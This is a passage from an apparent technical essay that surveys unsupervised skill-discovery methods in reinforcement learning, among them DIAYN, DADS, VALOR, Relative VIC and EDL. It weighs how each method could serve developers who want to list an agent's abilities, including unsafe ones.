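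Because DADS conditions on the current state, it can also distinguish skills that visit the same states in different orders. Suppose one skill moves the agent clockwise round the edge of the four-by-four room and another moves it anticlockwise. Both visit the same cells equally often, so a discriminator that receives one cell at a time can do no better than chance, and DIAYN's reward is zero. The two skills lead to different next cells from every position, so DADS gives the full reward of ln 2. The difference between the methods is smaller for robots, because their state usually includes velocity, which reveals the direction of travel.

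### Planning with a list of skills

The skill-dynamics model has a second use. It can predict where a skill would take the agent without running it, so a planner can string skills together for a new task with no further training. Sharma and colleagues describe the procedure for an ant that has to reach a goal:

1. Draw a batch of candidate plans, each a sequence of codes.
2. Use the model to simulate each plan, holding each code for several steps.
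3. Score the simulated paths with the task's reward.
4. Shift the distribution of plans towards those that scored well, and repeat from step 1 a few times.
5. Run the first code of the resulting plan on the agent, then plan again from wherever it ends up.

In the basic set-up, the planner drew 50 plans at a time and held each code for ten steps. It got the ant closer to its goals than a leading method that modelled the effects of individual actions, even when that method had trained on the test goal. When the ant received reward only on arrival, the planner still worked for goals up to about 20 metres away, while an agent trained in the usual way to reach goals did not learn to navigate.

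For an inventory, this is an advantage over DIAYN because each entry comes with a forecast of the skill's effects. The developer with the forbidden upper floor could search for sequences of skills that lead there, including sequences the agent has never carried out. Such sequences are part of the agent's repertoire, but a plain list of skills omits them. The search depends on the model's accuracy, however. If it finds no route to the upper floor, the reason may be that the model never learned what happens when the agent throws a slab.

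### The problem of flips

The half-cheetah learned backflips with DIAYN. With DADS, it learned to run forwards and backwards with several gaits. Sharma and colleagues say DADS discourages flips because the landing is hard to predict. Their ant also rarely flipped over.

Suppose there are 20 codes, and only one of them makes the half-cheetah flip. While the body is upside down, DIAYN's discriminator can identify the code with certainty, so each step gives a reward of 3.0 nats. How the half-cheetah lands doesn't affect this reward as long as other skills rarely pass through the same postures.

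Under DADS, the landing earns little reward, because a body about to hit the ground will land in much the same range of ways whichever code is active. If the model assigns each of ten landing postures a probability of 0.1 under every code, the reward is ln(0.1/0.1), which is zero. A running stride that only one of the 20 codes would produce earns up to 3.0.

The formula does not penalise unpredictability in itself. If the flipping code led to ten landings that no other code could produce from the same position, each would have a probability of 0.1 against an average of 0.005, and would still earn 3.0. The actual model, however, represents the next state as a mixture of four bell curves of fixed width, so it cannot represent great uncertainty about a landing. Flips therefore probably earn less than they would under the exact formula.

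Kwon's corrected version of VIC, which learned triple backflips, rewards variety in how episodes end, whatever causes that variety. Using three methods on the same half-cheetah body therefore led to three different answers about whether it does flips. A developer who relied on the list from DADS would conclude that the half-cheetah mostly runs.

DADS tends to miss behaviours with erratic outcomes, such as throws, falls and collisions. With the XLand agent, it would have discouraged the throwing that began the slab trick, which is what the developer most needed to know about. DIAYN tends to miss behaviours that pass through the same states as others in a different order, such as the two circuits of the room. Running both methods and merging the lists would close some of these gaps, but both could still miss an erratic behaviour that shares its states with others.

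### How reliably a code produces the same behaviour

An entry is supposed to describe something the agent can reliably do. Sharma and colleagues tested the reliability of ant skills by running each one several times and measuring how far the paths spread out relative to the distance covered. Paths from the same DADS skill stayed close together, while those from the same DIAYN skill spread out much more. In this comparison DIAYN's discriminator received only the ant's position, because otherwise the method did not produce competitive walking skills.

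In the divided room, a skill can be perfectly recognisable and still vary a great deal. Code 1 keeps the agent in the upper half, so the discriminator is always right, but the agent spends only an eighth of its time in any particular cell. "Stays in the upper half" would therefore be a reliable entry, but "goes to the top left corner" would not. A developer who describes a DIAYN skill after watching one run may describe only one of the many things that the code produces. The randomness term makes this worse because it rewards variation within each skill.

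The spread matters when an agent has to use its skills. Sharma and colleagues trained a controller to steer the ant towards goals by choosing a new skill every ten steps. It succeeded with DADS's skills and failed with DIAYN's. Eysenbach and colleagues had earlier steered an ant with DIAYN's skills, but only to the corners of a square with four-metre sides, and they had altered the ant's joints to make it more stable. Sharma and colleagues placed goals up to 15 metres away in each direction. The two results are compatible because small deviations add up over a long route, so DIAYN's skills may be dependable enough for short trips but useless for long ones.

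DADS produces a more reliable list partly because it avoids behaviours that come out differently each time. This is clearly an improvement for a robot that has to walk to a goal. But a behaviour that works one time in five may still belong on a developer's list for assessing risks, with its success rate noted, and DADS will tend to leave it out.

### DADS on a real robot

The results described so far come from simulations. Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small four-legged robot called D'Kitty on a laboratory floor. Ordinary DADS discards its data after each round of training, which is too wasteful for real hardware. The new version is *off-policy*, meaning it also learns from runs by earlier versions of the policy. It recalculates the rewards for those runs with the latest skill-dynamics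 model, and when it trains that model, it gives more weight to old steps whose actions the current policy would be likely to repeat. In simulation, this made learning up to four times as efficient.

Training took about 300,000 steps and 20 hours over three days. The robot learned to stay upright within the first hour. After five or six hours it had a systematic gait but moved in fairly random directions. After about 16 hours it could move reliably in different directions. The team then drew codes at random for 20 trials of ten seconds each. The robot travelled 2.17 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.59, and fell in 5 per cent of the trials.

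A 5 per cent fall rate over 20 trials means one fall, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 25 per cent. Each trial also used a randomly drawn code, so the figure describes the set of skills as a whole, and a developer can't use it to judge whether any particular skill is safe.

The laboratory setup also affected the list of skills. The robot trailed cables that restricted its movement, and Sharma and colleagues think this encouraged it to adopt several gaits and simpler, more dependable motions. As its walking improved, it ran out of space, so they shortened the runs from 200 steps to 60. They eventually had to stop training while the reward was still rising, and they expected further training to reveal more skills. People also had to set the robot back on its feet, tighten screws and occasionally replace motors.

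In *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues describe these D'Kitty skills as relatively simple movements with unwanted motion artifacts. They trained a larger four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, in simulation and ran the skills on the real machine. Their system uses DIAYN's reward for only some parts of the state. They compared DIAYN with METRA, a newer method that rewards distance, by measuring how much the skills differed from one another. METRA scored higher for the robot's position (9.8 against 0.39), and DIAYN scored higher for turning (1.07 against 0.21). They conclude that DIAYN suits quantities with a limited range, such as orientation, where a robot can't keep drifting further away.

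They also noticed a problem with the usual practice of holding the code constant for a whole run. Agents trained this way "lock in" to their first skill and keep behaving the same way when the code changes halfway through. They attribute this to the agent learning to infer the skill from its current state and staying where it already collects reward. Drawing new codes several times per run fixed the problem. Without that change, an entry in the list might hold only for runs that begin with its code.

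Finally, they added a hand-written reward for standing steadily, which the robot could weigh against the other rewards. In one set of tests, it reduced forbidden contacts involving the thighs from about 4 per cent of steps to 0.03 per cent. Such a reward makes sense for skills meant for use on an expensive robot, but a developer compiling an inventory might prefer to leave it out, because the list is supposed to reveal unsafe behaviours, among other things.

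### A finite set of codes or a continuous space

DIAYN normally uses a finite set of codes, so whoever sets up the training decides the length of the list in advance. With twenty codes, the list has twenty entries, regardless of how many things the agent can do.

Sharma and colleagues compared 20 separate codes with a continuous code, a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. The continuous code gave the ant a much greater variety of paths and made planning work better. The ant's direction of travel also changed smoothly with the code, so a code halfway between two others gave an intermediate direction. But a continuous space has no separate entries to count, so to list its skills, somebody has to decide how different two codes' behaviours must be to count as separate skills.

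Ji and colleagues prove that keeping the codes equally likely loses nothing when the code is continuous, because the policy can devote a larger region of the code space to a behaviour that should come up more often. With VIC's three options, half of the space could lead to state 1, and the two duplicates could share the other half. The duplicates would remain as a wide region in which changing the code has no effect on the outcome.

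Continuous codes are harder to train with some methods. Cathomen and colleagues note that DIAYN performed worse with them, although later researchers found them better than a very large finite set. Their compromise starts with codes that each select almost exactly one skill. Once the discriminator is accurate enough, they gradually introduce blends of skills until every blend is equally likely. Some recent methods still require a finite set. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025), which rewards skills for concentrating on different parts of the state space, lists this requirement as one of its limitations.

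Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that both finite and continuous codes can distort a list of skills. When a finite set runs out of codes, unrelated behaviours have to share one. When all codes come from a single continuous distribution, different behaviours can come to overlap. Their method, DiMS, uses a mixture of several distributions, each forming a cluster of skills. One part of the code picks a cluster, and a continuous part picks a behaviour within it. DiMS learns where the clusters lie from the states the agent visits, while a separate bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

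For an inventory, this suggests a list with headings. One cluster might cover running and another jumping, each with continuous variations in speed or height. Ma and colleagues tested DiMS on a benchmark of 12 tasks with three simulated bodies, where agents practise for two million steps without a task and then get 100,000 steps to learn one. DiMS had the best overall result of the 11 methods compared, and it did worse when its mixture was replaced with a finite set of codes. But on the tasks for a two-legged walker, it did slightly worse than an established method. Ma and colleagues suspect that the walker has fewer possible skills, which makes such a flexible code a hindrance. These scores measure how quickly an agent learns tasks, and a code that speeds up learning doesn't necessarily divide behaviours in a way a person would find sensible.

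What a heading refers to can also change. DiMS has another continuous input that arranges the clusters, and when Ma and colleagues varied it in a test maze, the clusters moved from room to room. "Cluster 3" therefore has no fixed meaning unless one also specifies that input. A person still chooses the number of clusters before training, and Ma and colleagues leave to future work a version that would add clusters as the agent needs them.

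## When skills that can be told apart are trivial

The methods described so far all reward an agent when a network can infer the agent's code from the states it visits. The reward doesn't depend on how much two skills differ. A hundred codes may therefore produce a list of a hundred skills that a network can tell apart but a person would describe in the same words.

### Mutual information ignores distance

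An agent in a long corridor has two skills. The first ends in a strip one metre wide, and the second ends in another one-metre strip ten metres further on, with every point in a strip equally likely. For a continuous quantity such as position, the entropy of an even spread is the logarithm of its width. The two strips together are 2 metres wide, so H(S) = ln 2 = 0.693. Each skill's own strip is 1 metre wide, so H(S|Z) = ln 1 = 0. The mutual information is the difference, 0.693 nats.

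If everything shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the strips are a tenth of a millimetre wide and a millimetre apart. H(S) falls to ln 0.0002 = −8.517, and H(S|Z) falls to ln 0.0001 = −9.210. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative.) Both have dropped by ln 10,000, so their difference is still 0.693 nats.

*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z) for any invertible function f. Such a function relabels the states without giving any two of them the same label. Shrinking and shuffling are both examples. If the four-by-four room is painted like a chessboard, two skills that end on black and white squares respectively have the same mutual information as two that end in the upper and lower halves. DIAYN's randomness term makes it favor the second pair, because the border between the halves is shorter.

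The differences between skills can shrink only as far as the agent's jitter does. An arm that trembles by a centimetre can't hold two recognisable positions a millimetre apart. But simulated robots can be very steady, and the training program reads their joint angles exactly. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) warns that a policy may encode its skill in whether the tip of an arm rises 9 or 10 centimetres at a certain moment, with the rest of the motion unchanged. In one policy trained for the paper, every skill appeared to turn the agent clockwise. To counter this, the paper adds noise to the input of the network that guesses the skill, so skills have to differ more to be recognised. As with the assumed sensor noise in empowerment, whoever sets the noise level decides how far apart two entries in the list must be.

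### Half-cheetahs that stand still

*Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (Klemsdal, Herland and Murad, 2021) ran DIAYN on the half-cheetah with 50 codes and found that many of the skills were static poses. The body shook slightly around each pose, and the discriminator still identified the skill more than 90 per cent of the time. If the discriminator gives the correct code a probability of 90 per cent, the reward is ln(0.9/0.02), or 3.8 nats. The maximum is ln 50, or 3.9 nats, so learning to run could add at most 0.1 nats per step.

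They then let each skill run for 1,000 steps and measured how far the body travelled. On average over five training runs, the best forward skill covered 76.6 units, but the middle half of the skills ended between −0.1 and 0.3. This is compatible with the running and backflips that Eysenbach and colleagues found, because a set of 50 skills can contain a few that run and several dozen that just hold a pose. A video of the best skills won't show the ones that hold a pose.

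Continuous codes make the problem easier to see. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, write the reward for a common version of DIAYN as

−½ ‖z − μ(s)‖² + a constant,

where μ(s) is the network's estimate of the code. The agent earns the most when the estimate is exactly right. If z is a number between −1 and 1, the agent could walk 10z metres and the network could divide the distance by 10. Alternatively, the agent could bend one joint by z/100 of a degree and the network could multiply the angle by 100. Both solutions earn the same, and bending a joint is far easier to learn. On the four-legged ant, continuous versions of DIAYN and DADS learned only to strike poses unless the researchers restricted what counted as a difference.

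Trivial skills can also take the place of important ones. In the 2023 paper, Park and colleagues tested DIAYN on a robot arm with an object in front of it. The arm learned to put its gripper in different places and ignored the object. In VIC's grid with three blocks, by contrast, the agent learned to push the blocks, perhaps because it could earn at most 3.6 nats from its own position. A robot arm's position is continuous and has no such limit. A developer who read the list of the arm's skills would find dozens of gripper positions but no entry for pushing, although the arm can push.

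### VALOR, which judges the whole run

In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tried to make the differences between skills more meaningful by giving the discriminator the whole trajectory. They wanted their method, VALOR, to learn skills such as "move in a circle" instead of "go to X".

They compare the arrangement to an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one turns data into a code and the other recovers the data from it. Here the roles are unusual. The policy and the environment together turn the skill code into a trajectory, and a network called the *decoder* recovers the skill code from the trajectory. Writing τ for the trajectory, VALOR maximises the average of

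ln P(z|τ) + β × (the randomness of the actions),

where P is the decoder's guess and β is a small weight, 0.001 in the experiments. VIC and DIAYN fit the same template, with decoders that guess from single states instead of the whole run.

VALOR's decoder has three restrictions:

- It never receives the actions. Otherwise the agent could signal its code through the actions themselves and ignore its surroundings.
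- It reads the run as a sequence, using a network that processes it both forwards and backwards. It can therefore distinguish the clockwise and anticlockwise circuits of a room, which DIAYN could not.
- It receives only the changes between 11 equally spaced moments in the run, so rapid jitter between those moments goes unrecorded.

The last restriction deals with the frozen half-cheetahs. If an agent holds one pose throughout a run, every change is zero. Holding a different pose gives the same row of zeros, so the decoder does no better than chance at telling the two apart, and the agent gets no more reward than chance would give.

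The remedy is incomplete, however. The ten changes add up to the difference between the first state and the last, so if every run starts in the same posture, an agent can shift slightly into a new pose at the beginning, which identifies its code, and then freeze. VALOR's objective is also still a form of mutual information, so shrinking every movement by the same factor, such as replacing a large circle with a tiny one, leaves it unchanged.

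VALOR also introduced a way to train with many codes. All three methods trained poorly when they started with many codes, so Achiam and colleagues started with a few. Whenever the decoder's typical probability for the correct code reached about 0.86, they increased the number of codes K to 1.5K + 1, rounded down, up to a preset maximum. Starting from two codes with a maximum of 64, K would go to 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 40, 61 and then 64. At a probability of 0.86, 64 codes are equivalent to about 0.86 × 64 = 55 perfectly recognisable skills.

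### A comparison of three methods

Achiam and colleagues trained VALOR, VIC and DIAYN with 64 codes and three random seeds each, giving 192 behaviours per method for each robot. They measured how far the half-cheetah, the ant and a snake-like swimmer travelled, and how many times the ant turned round.

The three methods did about equally well. All found half-cheetah and ant gaits with a range of speeds and directions, but few of the swimmer's behaviours moved it more than three units from its starting point. DIAYN learned faster, because it gives a reward at every step, but it was more likely to produce skills that move to a fixed pose and stay there. Gradually increasing the number of codes made training faster and the results more consistent between seeds, but it did not make the behaviours more varied in any large or consistent way.

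These results are tentative. The measurements cover distance and turning, so they would miss most of what VALOR was designed to add. Achiam and colleagues call the evaluation partly subjective and caution against treating it as definitive. Their DIAYN skills also moved less than those Eysenbach and colleagues reported, a difference Achiam's group attributes to using a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The same method on the same body can therefore add more or fewer trivial entries to an inventory, depending on a detail of training.

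### More behaviours or finer slices

With the gradual increase, VALOR taught a simple point robot hundreds of behaviours that the decoder could distinguish. Achiam and colleagues caution that this may only be "increasingly fine-grained binning of already-learned behaviors" rather than a sign that the robot can do more.

If a robot can move in any direction, 64 codes can be assigned directions about 5.6 degrees apart. With 1,024 codes, the maximum in this experiment, neighbouring directions would be about a third of a degree apart, so two neighbouring skills would put the robot in positions about 6 millimetres apart after one metre of travel. The list of skills would be sixteen times as long but would still contain only movement in a straight line.

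The number of codes this slicing produces depends on the decoder as well as the agent. A small network confuses neighbouring directions, so its recognition rate stays under 0.86 and the program stops adding codes. A larger network can learn to separate them, so the number of codes keeps rising. In early experiments, Achiam and colleagues noticed that the greater the decoder's capacity, the more easily it picked up differences too small for a person to detect.

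Measuring empowerment accurately therefore conflicts with producing a readable list. The discriminator's guess gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so the best available network gives the most accurate measurement. But a better network also separates skills by finer differences, which fills the list with near-duplicates. A network that detects only the differences a reader would notice might produce a more readable list.

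Complex bodies raise a different problem. Achiam and colleagues built a simulated humanoid called Toddler, with 335 numbers describing its state and 35 controlling its actions. After 15,000 rounds of training, it had learned only 40 behaviours. All were extremely unnatural, and none involved crawling or walking. A simulated hand mastered 64 codes in under 2,000 rounds, with behaviours that included pointing, bringing thumb and forefinger together, and some poses that would be painful for a person. Achiam and colleagues explain that the behaviours people consider natural are a tiny share of everything a complex body can do, and that nothing in the objective favours them.

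Bodies of this kind are still hard for unguided methods. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* tested DIAYN and the distance-based METRA on a humanoid with 69 controls. The head, torso and limbs moved independently and without recognisable structure.

Being unnatural is a different fault from being trivial, though. A developer learns nothing new from a twitch that differs only slightly from another twitch. A strange way of moving might be what the developer hoped to find, as the XLand agent's slab trick was. But a list of forty strange movements describes an agent poorly if it leaves out that the agent can also walk.

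### Skills defined by the change they make

*Relative Variational Intrinsic Control* (Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2020) addresses another way skills can be trivially different. VIC's discriminator can use both the first and last state of a run, but it usually learns to ignore the first. Each skill then leads the agent to its own final state, wherever the agent starts. A large environment has enough final states to give each skill a different one, but many of these states are meaningless.

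Their method, Relative VIC, trains two networks. One guesses the skill from the first and last states, and the other from the last state alone. The reward is

r = q(z | first, last) − q_abs(z | last).

The agent earns reward when the start of the run is needed to identify the skill. In a corridor, "go to the left end" and "go to the right end" earn nothing, because the final state is enough to identify them and both networks assign a probability of 1 to the correct skill. "Move one step left" and "move one step right" do earn reward. If runs start in many places, most final positions are equally compatible with either skill, so the second network, which is given only the final state, can only assign 0.5. The first network is also given the start and assigns 1, so the reward is the difference, 0.5.

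Baumli and colleagues trained 16 skills with each method, using only images from the screen. On a two-jointed arm, each VIC skill moved the arm to one fixed position and rarely opened it. Each Relative VIC skill rotated the joints by a certain amount from their current position. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, VIC's skills learned to reach places near the top of the screen. When the researchers placed the character near the bottom, those skills often did nothing. Relative VIC's skills were loosely directional and worked in more places. They also helped an agent learn faster in most of the six games tested, although the results were mixed.

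Relative VIC improves an inventory in one respect, because "moves left from anywhere" is a more general entry than "goes to the top of the ladder, if it starts nearby". But it also discourages entries that a developer might need. A skill that reaches the forbidden upper floor from any starting point gets little or no reward, because it is easy to recognise from its final state. The method also doesn't require the changes to be large, so rotations of 10 degrees and 10.1 degrees count as different skills if the networks can distinguish them.

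### Telling the method which differences matter

The usual response is to have a person decide which differences count, most simply by restricting the discriminator's input. For walking robots, researchers often supply only the body's x and y coordinates, so the agent gets no reward for poses alone and has to move around.

Park and colleagues (2022) point out two drawbacks of this restriction, which are that somebody has to choose the coordinates and that the agent neglects every behaviour they don't record. For example, an ant that flips onto its back on the spot looks the same as one that stands still. The invariance also remains, because two positions, like two poses, can be a millimetre apart and still be told apart.

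Klemsdal and colleagues tried to learn the restriction from examples. They recorded ten runs by an expert policy and some random behaviour, then trained a network to distinguish the two. The first part of that network compressed each state into three or five numbers, and DIAYN's discriminator received only those. The table gives the distances the 50 skills travelled in 1,000 steps, averaged over five training runs.

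| Body | Discriminator's input | Furthest back | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Furthest forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Full state | −9.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 76.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Five numbers | −129.0 | −6.1 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 121.2 |
| Hopper | Full state | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Hopper | Five numbers | −3.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| Ant | Full state | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
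| Ant | Five numbers | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The half-cheetah's skills spread out much further, although many still barely moved. The ant's skills hardly changed, even though a good ant policy travels hundreds of units in the same time. Klemsdal and colleagues inspected one of the versions with three numbers and found that the numbers reflected both the ant's speed and the speeds of its individual joints. Twitching one joint is easier than coordinating eight to walk, so the ant could still learn trivial skills.

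*Example motions.* *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) also starts from recordings, but uses them to organise the codes before the agent explores. It uses 20 human motions of five kinds: walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. A network learns to place all the states of one motion at nearly the same point on a sphere, and different motions at different points. The codes are points on the same sphere. DIAYN's reward then measures how closely the current state's point matches the code, so the agent learns to imitate a motion when given the code at that motion's point, while other codes lead to new behaviour.

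The humanoid learned all five kinds of motion. The recordings contained a single sidestep to the right, but the agent learned to sidestep while turning by various amounts. It also learned to punch at new targets. For a fair comparison with DIAYN and METRA, the researchers drew 500 of their codes at random and picked the closest match to each recording. For running, the distance from the recorded style was still 132 for DIAYN and 140 for METRA, against 9.4 for the new method. But the new skills are mostly variations on the recordings. The paper leaves combinations of skills, such as walking while punching, to future work.

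*Chosen parts of the state.* Cathomen and colleagues (2025) have the user divide the state into parts, such as position, turning rate, height and tilt. Each part gets its own section of the skill code and its own reward, which may come from DIAYN or METRA. The resulting list has clear headings, and an operator can combine entries, for example to make the robot crouch while it rotates. Their added reward for standing steadily also made the skills easier to recognise. In a navigation test, a controller that used the combined skills reached about 80 per cent of its goals, compared with 3 per cent when it used skills from DIAYN alone.

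The method did less well with contact and obstacles. When the researchers added the position of a box to the state, the robot seldom learned to walk up to the box and push it, and the pushes it did learn often relied on violent collisions. They also tried adding the position of each foot. The training included mirrored copies of every movement, to encourage symmetrical skills. The robot learned to lift a single foot only without these copies, so the mirroring made the list of skills omit something the robot could do.

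*Human judgement during training.* Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, ask a person to compare pairs of short clips and say which is better. A network learns a reward from these preferences, and the agent trains on

r = α × (preference reward) + (skill discovery reward).

They tested the method, HaSD, in a round room with four hazardous areas, mostly using a program in place of the person. A second controller then used the skills to reach random goals, without information about the hazards. With HaSD's skills, it reached 98.5 per cent of the goals, with an average hazard cost of 6.7. With skills from the same discovery method without preferences, it reached 99.5 per cent, with an average of 12.0. Raising α makes the skills safer but reduces the area they cover. With only 40 comparisons, the skills were about as unsafe as skills learned without guidance.

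Comparisons work less well when there are many kinds of behaviour, because preferring one clip to another doesn't identify the kind of behaviour it shows. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) therefore uses labels. The person puts each clip into a category, such as "running" or "jumping", or marks it "irrelevant", and a network learns to predict these labels. One part of the skill code specifies a category, and the agent earns extra reward when its behaviour fits that category. Dividing the codes equally between categories prevents most skills from falling into the easiest one.

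In a room with up to 16 target sectors, this method covered the sectors fairly evenly, while the version that used comparisons deteriorated once there were four or more. In simulated walking tasks, it generally did better than five other approaches. A program again supplied most of the labels. In one test, the researchers supplied 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes, and they disagreed with the program on 30 per cent of them.

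*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang and Moerland, 2025) uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on broad data, to score states according to a person's wishes. These scores re-weight the skill discovery reward, so a distinctive behaviour earns less if it passes through unwanted states. The paper reports that earlier methods taught a cheetah robot to roll in all directions, while its method eliminated the flipping and rolling and kept the agent out of hazardous areas. *COLLIE* (2026) aims to provide similar guidance using a few human labels and no additional training for the guidance itself.

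Some methods use safety constraints to forbid certain states. A large portion of discovered skills can be dangerous, according to Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), because the discovery methods favour dynamic and exploratory behaviour. Their paper, *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, adds a network that estimates whether a skill will break rules set by the user. In simulated manipulation tasks, the agent could then combine its skills for new purposes without breaking those rules.

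*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) does this for robots that learn in the real world, where a fall can break the machine. The user writes a cost function that is zero or negative in safe states and positive elsewhere. Training keeps the expected total cost, with later steps discounted, at or below zero for every skill. Because the limit applies to the total, a skill that is briefly unsafe could still meet it if negative costs from safe states offset the positive ones.

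### What guidance takes off the list

The methods for human feedback and safety are designed for people who want to use the skills, so leaving out the rolls, falls and collisions is an advantage. Hussonnois and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their method learns only skills that are meaningful to people, and call this desirable when the goal is aligned behaviour.

A developer checking what an agent can do has the opposite interest. If the training forbids the upper floor, the list will contain no entry for reaching it, and the developer can't tell whether the agent is unable to get there or the constraint kept it from practising. DIAYN and DADS already produced different results on whether the half-cheetah can flip. With guidance, the result also depends on what someone wants. Yang and Moerland's method removes flips because people may not want them, while the 2026 labelling method taught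 the half-cheetah to backflip because flipping was one of the categories.

Milder guidance has a similar drawback, because it favours what somebody already had in mind, whether that is a direction of travel, a recorded motion or a named category. An inventory was supposed to be useful because it might reveal behaviours nobody had planned. A person labelling clips of the XLand agent might well have marked the thrown slab as irrelevant, since it would have looked like aimless throwing until the agent walked up it. In the labelling experiments, when the program drew clips at random, only 2 per cent of the one-legged hopper's clips fell into a relevant category. The rest were labelled "irrelevant", which would cover twitches and falls as well as any ability that nobody had thought to name.

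Sorting the results after an unguided search would let a person group near-duplicates under one heading and still read the unusual entries, but it can't recover skills that the search never found. At least half of the half-cheetah's 50 codes produced behaviours that barely moved it, and the robot arm never touched the object. Some pressure towards larger differences seems necessary during the search, and a developer would want it to come from something other than a list of approved behaviours.

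Developers can also keep the guidance adjustable. A version of HaSD trains one policy for a range of α, so that the user can choose the trade-off afterwards. At α = 0 it produces much the same skills as the unguided method, so a developer could compare these with the guided skills to see what the preferences had removed. Hussonnois and colleagues warn that α must not be negative, because the agent would then discover skills contrary to human values. But a developer might want a negative α in a simulator, where nothing can break. Reversing the preference for safe states would make the agent practise getting into unsafe ones, and would show some of the ways it can do so. It would still search only for the kinds of danger that people had taught it to recognise.

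## Why the learning signal discourages new behaviour

DIAYN's robot arm learned to put its gripper in many places but never pushed the object in front of it. Campos and colleagues traced gaps like this to the reward, which is higher for staying in familiar states than for reaching new ones. Repeated searches are therefore likely to miss the same behaviours, so a developer probably can't fill the gaps by merging the lists from several searches.

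### What an unfamiliar state is worth

Suppose there are N equally likely codes, and the discriminator has learned everything it can from the agent's past runs. The reward in VIC and DIAYN is then

r = ln q(z|s) − ln(1/N) = ln q(z|s) + ln N.

In a familiar state that only one skill visits, the discriminator gives the correct code a probability q of 1, so ln q is 0 and the agent receives the maximum reward, ln N. The discriminator has no data on a state that no run has reached, so it gives each code a probability of 1/N, and the reward is ln(1/N) + ln N = 0.

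The forward form, which DADS uses, leads to the same two figures. Leaving out DADS's dependence on the current state, as Campos and colleagues do, the reward is

r = ln [p(s|z) / ((1/N) Σ p(s|zᵢ))].

If only skill z visits the state, the sum has one non-zero term, so the ratio is N and the reward is ln N. In an unseen state, all the probabilities are practically zero. If each has the same tiny value ε, the ratio is ε/ε = 1 and the reward is 0.

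With ten codes, a familiar state gives a reward of up to 2.3 nats per step, so an agent that spends 20 steps in new territory can lose up to 46 nats. The loss is temporary, because after enough visits the discriminator learns which code leads there and the reward rises towards ln N. But a skill that is already easy to recognise receives ln N where it is, so moving would not increase its reward. A skill that shares its territory with one other receives only ln(N/2) and could do better elsewhere. To get there, however, it may have to cross states that belong to other skills, where its reward is negative.

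DIAYN's skills did get past such a barrier when they all went down a narrow hallway to reach a large room. Skills can fail to do this when the first room is big enough for all of them.

### Ten skills that stayed in the first room

Campos and colleagues tested this in a ten-by-ten maze with narrow gaps between its rooms. The agent could move in any direction but did not observe the walls. They recorded where it went with untrained networks, then trained ten skills with a simplified version of each form of the reward. Most of the trained skills went to different parts of the first room. Training had divided up the area that the untrained networks already reached, without enlarging it.

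The starting point also affected the result. In a corridor 12 units long, the same methods learned completely different skills when the agent started at the left instead of in the centre, although it could reach the same places from both.

The figure of zero for unseen states is an idealisation, since real networks extrapolate. In the maze, the trained discriminator's division of the first room extended to areas the agent had never visited. In the forward version, some skills had their highest reward in unexplored places, but the agent still didn't go there. For the reverse version, Campos and colleagues point out that a skill gets the maximum reward as soon as it enters its own region, so going further in doesn't increase the reward.

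### EDL separates exploring from learning skills

In the usual methods, the networks learn only from states that the policy visits, and the policy visits the states that those networks reward. Campos and colleagues break this loop with a method called EDL, after the title of their paper. It has three stages:

1. *Explore.* Collect a broad sample of states. This can come from a separate exploration policy, an existing data set or an "oracle", a program that already knows which states are valid.
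2. *Assign codes.* Train an autoencoder to sort the sample into as many groups as there are codes. Its decoder then gives q(s|z), the probability of each state under each code.
3. *Learn skills.* Train the policy with the reward ln q(s|z), which no longer changes as the policy does.

The decoder in the EDL experiments is a bell curve around the centre of each group, so each skill learns to go to one centre. When the sample was spread evenly over the maze, EDL's ten skills covered far more of it than the earlier methods' skills did. In the corridor, EDL learned similar skills from both starting points.

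The method's weak point is collecting the sample. In a simpler maze, an exploration policy trained to visit all states equally often collected a good enough sample without help. The policy failed in the maze with narrow gaps, so Campos and colleagues had to use an oracle to provide the sample. The agent also tended to get stuck, because the bell curve doesn't account for walls and so rewards an agent for standing on the wrong side of one. Campos and colleagues needed another technique to get the agent past these dead ends.

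An EDL list can only be as complete as its sample. When Campos and colleagues sampled only the right side of a tree-shaped maze, the agent learned skills only for that side. EDL could still help the developer with the forbidden upper floor, because it needs only states, not the actions that lead to them. The developer can add positions on the upper floor to the sample without knowing of any way up. If the agent learns a skill that gets there, the developer has found a route. But this tests only for a danger the developer has already thought of, and if no skill gets there, the agent may just have been stuck at a dead end.

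### A perfect score for 4 cells out of 100

EDL keeps mutual information as its objective and changes how the agent pursues it. *CIC* (Laskin, Liu et al., 2022) gives an example in which an agent can maximise this objective with very little exploration. An agent in a ten-by-ten grid has four skills, each of which moves it to a different neighbouring cell. The skills are equally likely, so H(Z) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The cell identifies the skill, so H(Z|S) is 0. The mutual information is therefore 1.39 nats, the maximum for four skills, although the agent has visited only 4 of the 100 cells.

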